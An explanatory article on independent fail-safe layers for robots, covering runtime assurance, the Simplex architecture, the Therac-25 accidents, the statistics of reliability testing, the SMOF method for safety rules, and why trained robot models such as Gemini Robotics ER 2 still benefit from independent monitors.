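# Fail-safe layers for robots: independent monitoring that can override the main program

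## What a fail-safe layer is

A fail-safe layer is a system that runs alongside a robot's main program, checks whether the robot is approaching a forbidden condition, and stops it or steers it away before it gets there. Ideally the layer has its own sensors, logic and connection to the motors or their power supply. Factories have long used simple versions, such as gate switches that cut power to a machine. Engineers now build more elaborate ones for mobile robots, walking robots, aircraft and machines whose main program is a neural network.

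A robot arm that hands parts to a worker across a bench has sensors in its joints that measure angle and speed, and a camera that shows where the parts lie. A computer reads these measurements, works out how each joint should move next, and sends commands to the drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. The arm moves, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times a second. The program that computes these commands is the *main controller*. It determines what the robot does to perform its task, whether an engineer wrote it or a training process produced it. A thermostat does the same job in a water heater.

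Now the worker leans in to pick up a dropped screw. If the main controller has instructions to slow the arm near people, it will probably do so. But a bug, a frozen camera image or a posture missing from the training data could defeat those instructions, and nothing else would stop the arm from hitting the worker's head. A *careful program* is a main controller written or trained to avoid harm, with nothing independent to stop it if it errs. A water heater with a good thermostat but no separate cut-out has the same weakness, because the water boils if the thermostat sticks.

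The *safety layer* sits between the main controller and the drives. A laser scanner used only by the layer measures the distance to the worker, and a small separate computer compares that distance with the speed of the arm. While the arm still has room to stop, the layer passes commands through unchanged. When little room is left, it blocks the command and brakes the arm, or cuts power to the drives. The water heater's equivalent is a thermal cut-out that disconnects the heating element whatever the thermostat does.

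*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a fail-safe layer as one extra block in an ordinary feedback loop. The main controller outputs a desired command, u_des. The block takes u_des and the machine's measured state, x, and outputs the command that reaches the motors, u_act. It has to keep x within the safety limits and keep u_act as close to u_des as those limits allow. This description doesn't depend on where u_des comes from, so the same layer can sit behind a human operator, a hand-written program or a neural network, and engineers need not verify it again each time someone updates the main controller.

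### The working vocabulary

Inside the layer, the *monitor* checks whether a breach is near, but it can't prevent one by itself. It triggers the *backup controller*, a simple, well-understood controller that takes over from the main program. In a driving-school car, the instructor is the monitor and the second brake pedal is the backup. Most robots need a backup no more sophisticated than that pedal.

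A *safety function* is one specific protective task. In a lift, for example, one safety function keeps the car from moving while the doors are open, and another makes a brake grip the rails if the cable breaks. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) gives the example of a mobile robot that must stay below a set speed while its arm is unfolded.

A *safe state* is a condition the robot can reach and stay in without endangering anyone. For the bench arm, standing still without drive power is usually enough. For a mobile robot, whether stopping is safe depends on where it stops, just as a car can stop safely in a parking bay but not on a level crossing. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a safety architecture for autonomous robots and tests it on a nuclear inspection robot with a single requirement, that the robot stop when it is too close to an obstacle. The paper's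 discussion acknowledges that a robot may stop in a hazardous place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues point to a safe circling path instead.

The *recoverable set* contains all the conditions from which the backup controller can still keep the robot safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate it with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver can prevent the crash. Under constant braking at rate a, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so a car at distance d is recoverable only if v² ≤ 2ad. With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop, so any closer car at that speed is outside the recoverable set even if it has not hit the wall.

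A *false trip* is an intervention when no breach was coming, like a smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast. False trips are annoying, and they may also lead people to disable the fail-safe layer. During the development of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, one pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

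Safety layers can also fail. A *common-cause failure* is one event or mistake that disables several supposedly independent parts together. Two alarm clocks on the same wall socket protect against a faulty clock, but a power cut silences both. *PFH* is the average rate of dangerous failures per hour of a safety function, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody. If a thousand homes each have a smoke alarm, the alarms run for a combined 8.76 million hours a year. If on average one of them goes dead unnoticed each year, the PFH is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades reliability by *performance level*, or PL, from a to e, with e the most demanding.

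### Fail-safe, fault-tolerant, harmless

A protective device is *fail-safe* if a fault in the device itself leads to a safe condition. The classic example is the railway air brake. In the simplest version, the driver braked by sending compressed air from the locomotive through a pipe to the brake cylinders. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train had no brakes. In 1872 George Westinghouse patented a design in which a drop in pipe pressure applies the brakes. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air and a valve that responds to the difference in pressure between the tank and the pipe. Full pressure in the pipe fills the tanks and holds the brakes off. When the pipe pressure falls, the valve lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, and the car brakes. The driver slows the train by letting a little air out of the pipe. If a hose bursts or a coupling parts, all the air in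 the pipe escapes and every car automatically brakes hard.

Robot builders use the same reversal. In many arms, a spring presses the brake onto the joint and an electric current holds it off, so a power cut stops the arm. An emergency-stop button usually opens a circuit that normally carries current, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

Even Westinghouse's brake is fail-safe only against some faults, so the term means little without a list of the faults it covers. A slow leak can drain the pipe without setting off an emergency application, as happened before the runaway at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can also empty the tanks faster than the pipe refills them.

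A *fault-tolerant* device keeps working after a fault. For example, an aircraft may carry three identical navigation units and compare their outputs so that it can carry on when one goes wrong. Aircraft need this because they cannot halt in the air, whereas the bench arm can stop and wait for a technician. An *inherently harmless* machine, such as a toy arm too weak to bruise a finger, has no dangerous state and so needs no monitor. Fail-safe design suits machines that are strong enough to hurt someone and can reach a safe state.

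### What the idea demands

A fail-safe layer needs a monitor that is separate from the main controller and that the controller cannot bypass. The layer must act before the robot breaches a safety limit.

Separating the monitor from the main program reduces how much of the system engineers have to get right. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for autonomous cars, describes a well-isolated monitor as a trusted base, a small part on which the safety of the whole can rest. Its example is the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that is derived from the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the same rationale and notes that safety monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. But prototypes can have less separation than their diagrams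 suggest. In the *Safe-ROS* trial, the safety system ran on the same hardware as the controller it supervised and shared some software packages with it. The architecture allows for separate hardware, but in the tested version a failure of the shared computer could have disabled both.

The layer has to sit on every path by which a command can reach the motors, so that the main program cannot bypass it. In computer security, this requirement is known as the reference monitor. The Robotarium, for example, is a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on a swarm of small wheeled robots over the internet. Its staff could not realistically check every submission in advance, so, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the laboratory treats each program as a black box and passes its commands through a filter that alters any likely to cause a collision. Auto GCAS deliberately departs from this principle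 by letting the pilot, who is the main controller, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, which helped to win pilots' trust. That reason for allowing an override does not apply to the main program of an unattended robot.

A fail-safe layer has to act early, as the example of the car and the wall shows. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule now can still lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted an impact while there was still enough height to recover, rolled the wings level, and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

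### Origins and names

Safety layers are older than robots. An interlock keeps a machine from running until a required condition is met, such as a guard being closed. A dead-man's control stops a vehicle when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. It spread with electric trams and trains in the early twentieth century, when drivers began to work alone. Both devices rely on a single signal, which can be misleading. At Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed, killing seven people.

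Programmable monitors made it possible to check many conditions together. In the mid-1980s ITT-Austria was developing ELEKTRA, an electronic system for controlling railway signals and points. Its safety module had roughly 100 to 200 rules. Railway engineers came to call such a module a *safety bag*.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one and switches to the second when the system reaches the edge of the states from which the second can recover. Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. For example, a fast, unproven program can sort a list while a checker examines the result, and a slow but proven program redoes the work if the result is wrong. The output is always correct, no matter who wrote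 the fast program. The principle is harder to apply to robots, because a wrong movement can't be discarded once the arm has made it.

Aerospace engineers usually say *runtime assurance*, and control theorists say *safety filter*. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) defines a safety filter as a device that determines in real time whether a desired command can go to the machine or needs to be modified. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses the same term to compare three current methods. The two terms overlap but are not exact synonyms. Hobbs and colleagues count Simplex, which switches from one controller to another, as one kind of runtime assurance, alongside filters that adjust the command gradually. They also note that engineers in many areas have reinvented the idea independently, so a literature search under one name will miss much of the field.

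### Asimov's laws and Clarke's controller

In 1940 Isaac Asimov, working with the editor John W. Campbell, formulated three Laws of Robotics for his short stories. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into the circuits of the robot's "positronic" brain, so that breaking them is supposed to be physically impossible. But the same brain also plans the robot's work and interprets words such as "human" and "harm", so the laws are part of the main program rather than an independent layer that can override it.

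Roger Clarke's two-part article *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993–1994) examined what engineers would need to make the laws work. Asimov had written that a robot would become inoperable long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. Clarke argued that this would require a high-order controller that detects any potential non-compliance and then reports it or immobilises the robot. He doubted that anyone could build one, since it "might well strain both the technology and the underlying science". The doubt is reasonable for the laws as Asimov wrote them, because the controller would have to recognise every form of injury, including injury through inaction. Engineers have made progress by building monitors that check much simpler conditions. Without any concept of harm, a monitor can use a laser scanner to measure that a person is 40 centimetres away, and a few lines of arithmetic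 to establish that the arm is moving too fast to stop in that distance.

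## Deciding whether a careful program is enough

The *worst-command test* distinguishes a robot with a safety layer from one with only a careful program. A robot passes if people would still be safe when its main controller issued the worst command it could at the worst possible moment. The likelihood of that command doesn't matter, only what would stop it from harming someone.

The worst command can be silence, if the program freezes while the arm is moving, or an ordinary movement at a bad time. Even a program without bugs can kill someone by sending a routine command when a person is in the way. In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a fault. As Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still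 running crushed him from behind.

The bench arm with a careful program fails the test because nothing independent stops a bad command. The designer can argue that bad commands will almost never occur, but then needs evidence of how rare they are.

Many programs also check their own commands, for example by rejecting any speed above a limit before the command leaves the computer. Such a check catches many mistakes and takes almost no effort to add. But it usually shares a processor, memory and sensor readings with the code it checks, so a crash or a frozen camera image can make both fail. The main controller's worst possible behavior includes skipping the check, so the check doesn't count as protection in the test.

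An independent layer would block the same command and brake the arm. If the layer works, it protects the worker, but only from the hazards it measures. If the layer limits only speed and the arm is holding a heavy casting over the worker's foot, the worst command is to open the gripper, which the layer would not block. Designers therefore have to repeat the test for each hazard.

### The Therac-25

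Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had replaced independent protective devices with a program that checked itself. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing its electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the beam hit the target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A third position held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position.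 The most dangerous command was therefore to fire at X-ray current without the X-ray equipment in place.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe arrangements. That machine could work without a computer, and AECL and its French partner CGR had added one for convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of the older hardware protection. Software positioned the turntable, checked its position with three small switches, and controlled whether the beam could fire.

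One programmer wrote the code over several years. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and did not justify the number.

AECL installed eleven machines. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

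| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | AECL suspected a switch; probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Never established |
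| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Fast editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Died three weeks later | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications | Counter overflow |

The operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and went back to change the letter to "e". She finished within eight seconds, while the program was setting the machine's bending magnets. The program checked for edits only while setting the first magnet. One routine detected the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another kept the X-ray beam settings it had already looked up. The screen showed that the beam was ready.

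When she started the treatment, the machine fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units of dose had been delivered, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. Harmless stops were common on these machines, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. So she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again. Three weeks later, a second patient received a fatal overdose after the same edit. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edit had to be typed quickly.

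The second Yakima accident came from a fault in the self-check. During set-up, the program verified the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. It added one to that variable on each of several hundred passes, but stored it in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" just as the variable rolled over, with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the full beam came on.

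After the Tyler deaths, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated why fuses blew and breakers tripped on the centre's Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that the students' unusual editing triggered the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler, but the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

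Accident records rarely offer such a direct comparison. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a bug, but patients died only on the Therac-25, which had no independent circuits to protect them. Good interlocks can also make the main program look safer than it is. The Therac-20's interlocks had hidden the bug, and AECL reused that machine's routines in the Therac-25. Engineers should therefore treat every intervention by a safety layer as a possible sign of a bug in the main program.

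Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause. They also list AECL's failure to follow up reports, poor software engineering and overconfident risk estimates. But in September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended to AECL that it add an independent sensor for the turntable's position. AECL modified the switches and software instead, and claimed that this improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Three more patients died of overdoses or their complications before AECL, under pressure from regulators and users, added the sensor, a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse.

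Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration later wrote that the agency could not be sure AECL had found every software fault, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. A designer whose robot passes the worst-command test can make the same argument.

### The arithmetic of testing

A developer might try to justify omitting the fail-safe layer by showing that the main program almost never issues the worst command. Where a robot could kill someone, a common target is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), which is the limit for performance level e.

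If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, a run of 30 million hours would be free of failures with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failure in that time can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one robot would need about 3,400 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also gives 30 million hours for 95% confidence, and 46 million for 99%. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence requires about 47 million hours.

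A fleet shortens the wait, since a thousand robots could collect 30 million hours in under three and a half years. Aircraft targets are much harder to reach. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

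Fleet hours also count only if the developer detects every failure and future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, according to Ladkin and Littlewood. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. A long record from customers who never entered that combination doesn't show how the software will behave for a customer who does. For a robot, the new input might be a mirrored cabinet or a worker kneeling behind a trolley.

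A program's record of running without failure no longer applies once the program is changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Even if the program is unchanged, by their analysis, an observer with no other evidence who has seen it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

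Robot software changes quickly. Google DeepMind published its report on the robot model Gemini Robotics 1.5 in October 2025 and announced the next generation at the end of July 2026. To collect 30 million hours of operation between those dates, the company would have needed about 4,100 robots running the same version day and night.

Another option might be to have several teams write the program separately and take a majority vote on the versions' outputs. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli explain why developers can't rely on this. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others,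 and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

A safety layer lets engineers replace one impossibly long test with two shorter ones. Suppose the main controller runs for 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, which indicates fewer than one per 1,000 hours. Engineers then stage 30,000 emergencies and the layer handles all of them, which indicates fewer than one miss in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a dangerous command gets past the layer less than once in 10 million hours. At one staged emergency a minute, the second test takes three weeks. If an update to the main controller doesn't create new kinds of emergency, engineers only have to repeat the 3,000-hour test, which ten robots can finish in under two weeks.

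Like the voting scheme, this multiplication relies on independence. The designer still has to justify assuming it, though this is easier when the layer has its own sensors and does a different, much simpler job. Littlewood and Strigini favour such separate, simple safety subsystems. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which never allowed designers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

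Testing alone can be enough where the stakes are lower. If the worst command can only cause a bruise, a designer might accept one such failure in 100,000 hours. Showing that takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred robots can complete in about four months.

### Robots trained on safety rules

The strongest current case for relying on a careful program is robot models that developers train and test on safety. In Google DeepMind's newest family, one model turns camera images and instructions into movements. A second, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task, talks to people and directs the first. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 as the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. The model can detect when someone comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. The Next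 Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the robot resumes only when the space is empty again.

The company measures this kind of ability with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV, whose second version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it draws on records of real injuries and uses generated video. It tests whether a model recognises a physical risk, judges how severe it is, and respects the limits of a particular robot body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, reports that extra training in reasoning produced the best scores yet for following safety constraints.

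The scores left plenty of room for improvement. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke at least 30% of constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) takes the results as evidence that larger models do not learn physical safety automatically and need training aimed at it. Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with ER 2. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests from the movement model, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

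Training can also cover dangers that a simple monitor can't. A laser scanner can't detect that a robot is about to set a plastic bowl on a hot stove, or hand bleach to someone who is cleaning with ammonia. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a long tail of such common-sense constraints in homes and other places with people. A well-trained model may be the only practical protection against these dangers, short of keeping the robot away from stoves and bleach. This is a good reason to train the main controller carefully, whether or not the robot also has a fail-safe layer.

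But a benchmark can't establish the failure rates that a strong robot needs. A model that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so to stay below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, it must get fewer than three in every 100 billion decisions dangerously wrong. Showing that with test questions would take about 108 billion correct answers in a row. If only one decision in a thousand matters for safety, it would still take about 108 million correct answers.

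Text benchmarks also reveal little about the consequences of physical action, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety. The survey adds that a simulator that resets after each attempt does not show that a robot can recover from a mistake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong score for one model does not show that the whole machine fails safely. It recommends a runtime monitor and a verified backup controller, in the style of Simplex.

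*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) instead treats safety as a property of the whole cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting, rather than of an isolated module. This view is right for the bleach, where the danger depends on what the robot understands. It is less convincing for a fast, heavy arm, because a separate module can stop the arm without understanding the task.

Google DeepMind uses physical safety measures as well as the trained model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* includes low-level physical safety subsystems in its approach, such as those for collision avoidance. Parada writes that each release combines "traditional physical safety measures" with AI safety methods. How much these measures add depends on what triggers them. ER 2 stops the robot by calling a safety tool, and in the worst case the model never makes the call. The stop passes the worst-command test only if something other than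 the model, such as a scanner wired to the brakes, can also trigger it.

The company that builds the robot largely decides whether a careful program is enough. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers declare the low-level control interfaces through which the model directs the machine. Developers can put an independent fail-safe layer beneath those interfaces or leave it out.

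### The case against a layer

The simplest objection to a fail-safe layer is its cost. Posch observes that industrial robots are so expensive that fencing adds little to the total. But a safety-rated laser scanner can cost several thousand dollars, far more than a household robot that sells for a few hundred. Cost is a good reason to omit the layer if the worst command would do no more harm than people accept from an ordinary appliance, but a poor one if the robot could kill, however cheap it is. AECL left out interlocks, and the harm fell on its customers and their patients. A cheap robot may also need only a cheap layer, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motor current.

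A fail-safe layer also adds faults of its own. Cables break, sensors drift, and the layer may override the main program at the wrong moment. If it cuts power to a humanoid in mid-stride, the robot may fall on the person the layer was meant to protect. Building the layer in hardware does not guarantee that it is simple, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a hardware device as complex as a program may be just as hard to validate. These objections are serious when the monitor would have to be nearly as complex as the main controller, or when no available response is reliably safe. They matter little when the layer is a scanner and a brake on an arm that can safely stand still.

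People can also rely too heavily on safety mechanisms. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had so many of them.

False trips are expensive and frustrating. A monitor that halts a production line for five minutes in every eight-hour shift wastes about 1% of the working time, and frequent stops tempt people to bypass it. If the trips come from a poor sensor or an overly strict limit, the designer can fix the sensor, adjust the limit or slow the robot down. Removing the monitor makes sense only if the risk without it is acceptable.

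The best alternative to a monitor is a robot too light and weak to hurt anyone. A moving part has kinetic energy ½mv², so a 10-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second carries 20 joules, while a half-kilogram arm at half a metre per second carries about 0.06. The light arm can pass the worst-command test without a monitor because no command can make its motors stronger than they are. *Safety in Embodied AI* predicts that progress in soft and compliant robots will build more safety into the body.

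The limit has to be physical, though. If only the main program limits a strong motor's force, a fault in the program can remove that limit. Small motors can also hurt people near the joint. A joint that produces 5 newton-metres of torque pushes with only 10 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm, about the weight of a litre of water. The same torque presses on a finger trapped two centimetres from the joint with 250 newtons, about the weight of a 25-kilogram sack. A cover over the gap keeps fingers out. If someone gives the arm a knife or a cup of boiling water, the designer has to apply the test again.

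For light work, an inherently harmless robot is usually better than a strong robot with a fail-safe layer, because it has no protective device that could fail or be bypassed. But a harmless robot can't lift an engine block or carry a patient. A designer who needs that strength can still reduce the danger before adding a layer, for example by slowing the arm. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy and braking distance to a quarter.

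## Choosing what to forbid and what the robot does instead

A safety layer can enforce only rules that its designers have written in terms of things it can measure. Designers therefore have to turn a goal such as "don't hurt anyone" into rules such as "brake if the platform goes faster than half a metre per second with the arm out". To do this, they list the hazards, find a measurable quantity that gives warning of each, set a limit with a margin, and choose what the layer does when the robot enters the margin.

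SMOF (Safety MOnitoring Framework) is a method that organises these steps and automates part of the last one. Mathilde Machin and colleagues at LAAS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, described it in *SMOF* (2018). Their test case was a wheeled robot with an arm, made by the German company Kuka. It picks up and carries boxes of parts in a factory it shares with workers.

### From a hazard to a rule

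The LAAS engineers looked for hazards with a version of HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry. They wrote down each step of the robot's work, applied guide words such as "no" and "later" to it, and asked what would happen. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives some of the results. If the robot presents its gripper to a worker later than expected, the worker may have stopped paying attention and the gripper could hit them. If the program plans the arm's path without considering whether the box is level, parts could fall on someone.

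The analysis produced 100 lines with some possible harm, which the team condensed into 13 invariants, statements that must always hold. One was that the robot must not tilt a gripped box beyond a set angle. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) reports that the monitor could handle only 7 of the 13. The hazards behind the other six need some other protection, such as a guard or a change to the robot.

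Guide words work on the steps that somebody has described, so they tend to miss dangers from outside the task, and a layer has no rule for a hazard that nobody thought of. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) added a checklist for robots that work around the public. It includes children who climb on the robot, deaf people who can't hear its warnings, and glass floors that confuse its sensors. They point out that none of the systematic methods they examined would identify the hazard of a user whose clothes are wet from the rain, and they don't claim that their own list is complete.

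The quantity a safety rule measures has to track the danger closely. In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground and whom it had failed to detect. A rule about the distance to the nearest *detected* person would not have helped him.

The limit then needs a margin, because the layer takes time to react. Suppose an arm must never exceed 250 millimetres per second, the reduced-speed limit in the robot standard ISO 10218-1. If the arm can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the layer needs 50 milliseconds to detect the problem and respond, the arm can gain another 50 millimetres per second. The layer therefore has to act at 200 millimetres per second. SMOF calls the conditions inside the margin *warning states* and those beyond the limit *catastrophic states*. The designer makes the margin wide enough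 that the robot can't go from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through a warning state.

The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a sensor fails, and rules written as permissions are the safer default. Woodman and colleagues wrote the speed rule as a permission, which lets the arm move only if its measured speed is at most 250 millimetres per second and the layer's confidence in that measurement is at least 0.6. If the sensor becomes unreliable, the confidence falls and the layer restricts the arm. They wrote another rule as a restriction, which slows a robot carrying an object if it detects a person with a confidence of at least 0.25. The low threshold is sensible because weak evidence should be enough to slow a robot, but a failed camera detects nobody, so this rule alone would let the robot carry on at full speed.

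### Keeping the robot able to work

A layer that never releases the brakes prevents every collision the robot could cause, but it also makes the robot useless. SMOF therefore places two requirements on a set of rules. *Safety* means that the robot can't reach a catastrophic state. *Permissiveness* means that from any state it can get to, the robot can still reach every non-catastrophic state s, which is written AG(EF s) in temporal logic. A program tries different assignments of interventions to warning states and uses a model checker, software that explores every possible sequence of states, to find those that meet both requirements.

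One of the Kuka robot's rules was that its arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform is moving faster than a set limit. The team divided speed into three ranges and the arm's position into two, which gives six states. At first the layer could only apply the platform's brakes, and SMOF found no solution, because braking couldn't stop the arm from unfolding once the platform was above the limit. To be safe, the layer would have had to brake every time the platform entered the margin, so the robot could never have driven fast, even with its arm folded.

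The team then gave the layer a second intervention, a lock that keeps a folded arm from extending. With it, SMOF found exactly one solution:

| | Below the margin | Within the margin | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | No action | Lock the arm | Lock the arm |
| Arm extended | No action | Brake | Catastrophic state |

An extra intervention can be expensive because it needs a new actuator or new software that is reliable enough for the layer. Masson suggests first asking whether the robot needs to drive that fast. If it doesn't, the brakes are enough. Her extension of SMOF lets engineers specify which states the job requires, so SMOF no longer rejects a solution just because it rules out a state the job doesn't need.

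The tilted box caused a different problem because the layer could stop the arm from rotating, but the robot could still close its gripper on a box when the gripper was already tilted too far. No set of rules was safe until the team either added a lock on the gripper or weakened the requirement. The industrial partner was willing to allow tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance. Weakening a requirement like this may be reasonable, but somebody should decide it openly and write down why.

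A better measurement can sometimes help resolve a conflict between a safety rule and the robot's task. The French company Sterela was developing a robot to check the brightness of airport runway lights. The robot must not hit obstacles, including the lamps, but it has to bring its light sensor close to them. The engineers added an observation that distinguished low obstacles from high ones, so that the safety layer could let the robot approach the lamps but keep it away from everything else. They also had to add an intervention that restricts the robot's movement towards the lamps.

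### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce every rule, however good its sensors. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits for a monitor of this kind that watches the program's steps. The monitor observes one run at a time and has no access to later steps, so it can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged by itself, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. Such rules say that some bad thing never happens, and computer scientists call them *safety properties*.

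"Never exceed 250 millimetres per second" is a safety property because the arm breaks the rule at a definite moment, and slowing down afterwards doesn't change that. A monitor can't enforce "Always help a person in danger" in the same way. A robot that hasn't helped yet might still do so in the next second, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and halting the robot would prevent it from helping.

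A deadline makes violations easier to identify, since a robot that must help within ten seconds has clearly broken the rule after eleven. But a monitor that can only halt the robot still can't enforce the deadline. As Schneider points out, one can stop a clock but not the passage of time, so a halted robot misses the deadline too.

A fail-safe layer controls only the robot, so it can't enforce "no person within 40 centimetres of the arm", because a worker can walk up to it. The rule could instead be "the arm doesn't move while a person is within 40 centimetres", which the layer can enforce if it detects the person early enough to stop the arm. Designers should check every rule and rewrite any that depends on somebody else's behavior.

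Schneider's result implies that several monitors that only stop the robot can run side by side and together enforce all of their rules. Layers that steer the robot are harder to combine. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, the two rules require opposite actions. SMOF therefore includes a final check that no two rules trigger incompatible interventions at once. Where standing still is safe, the risk of such conflicts is a good reason to prefer a layer that only stops the robot.

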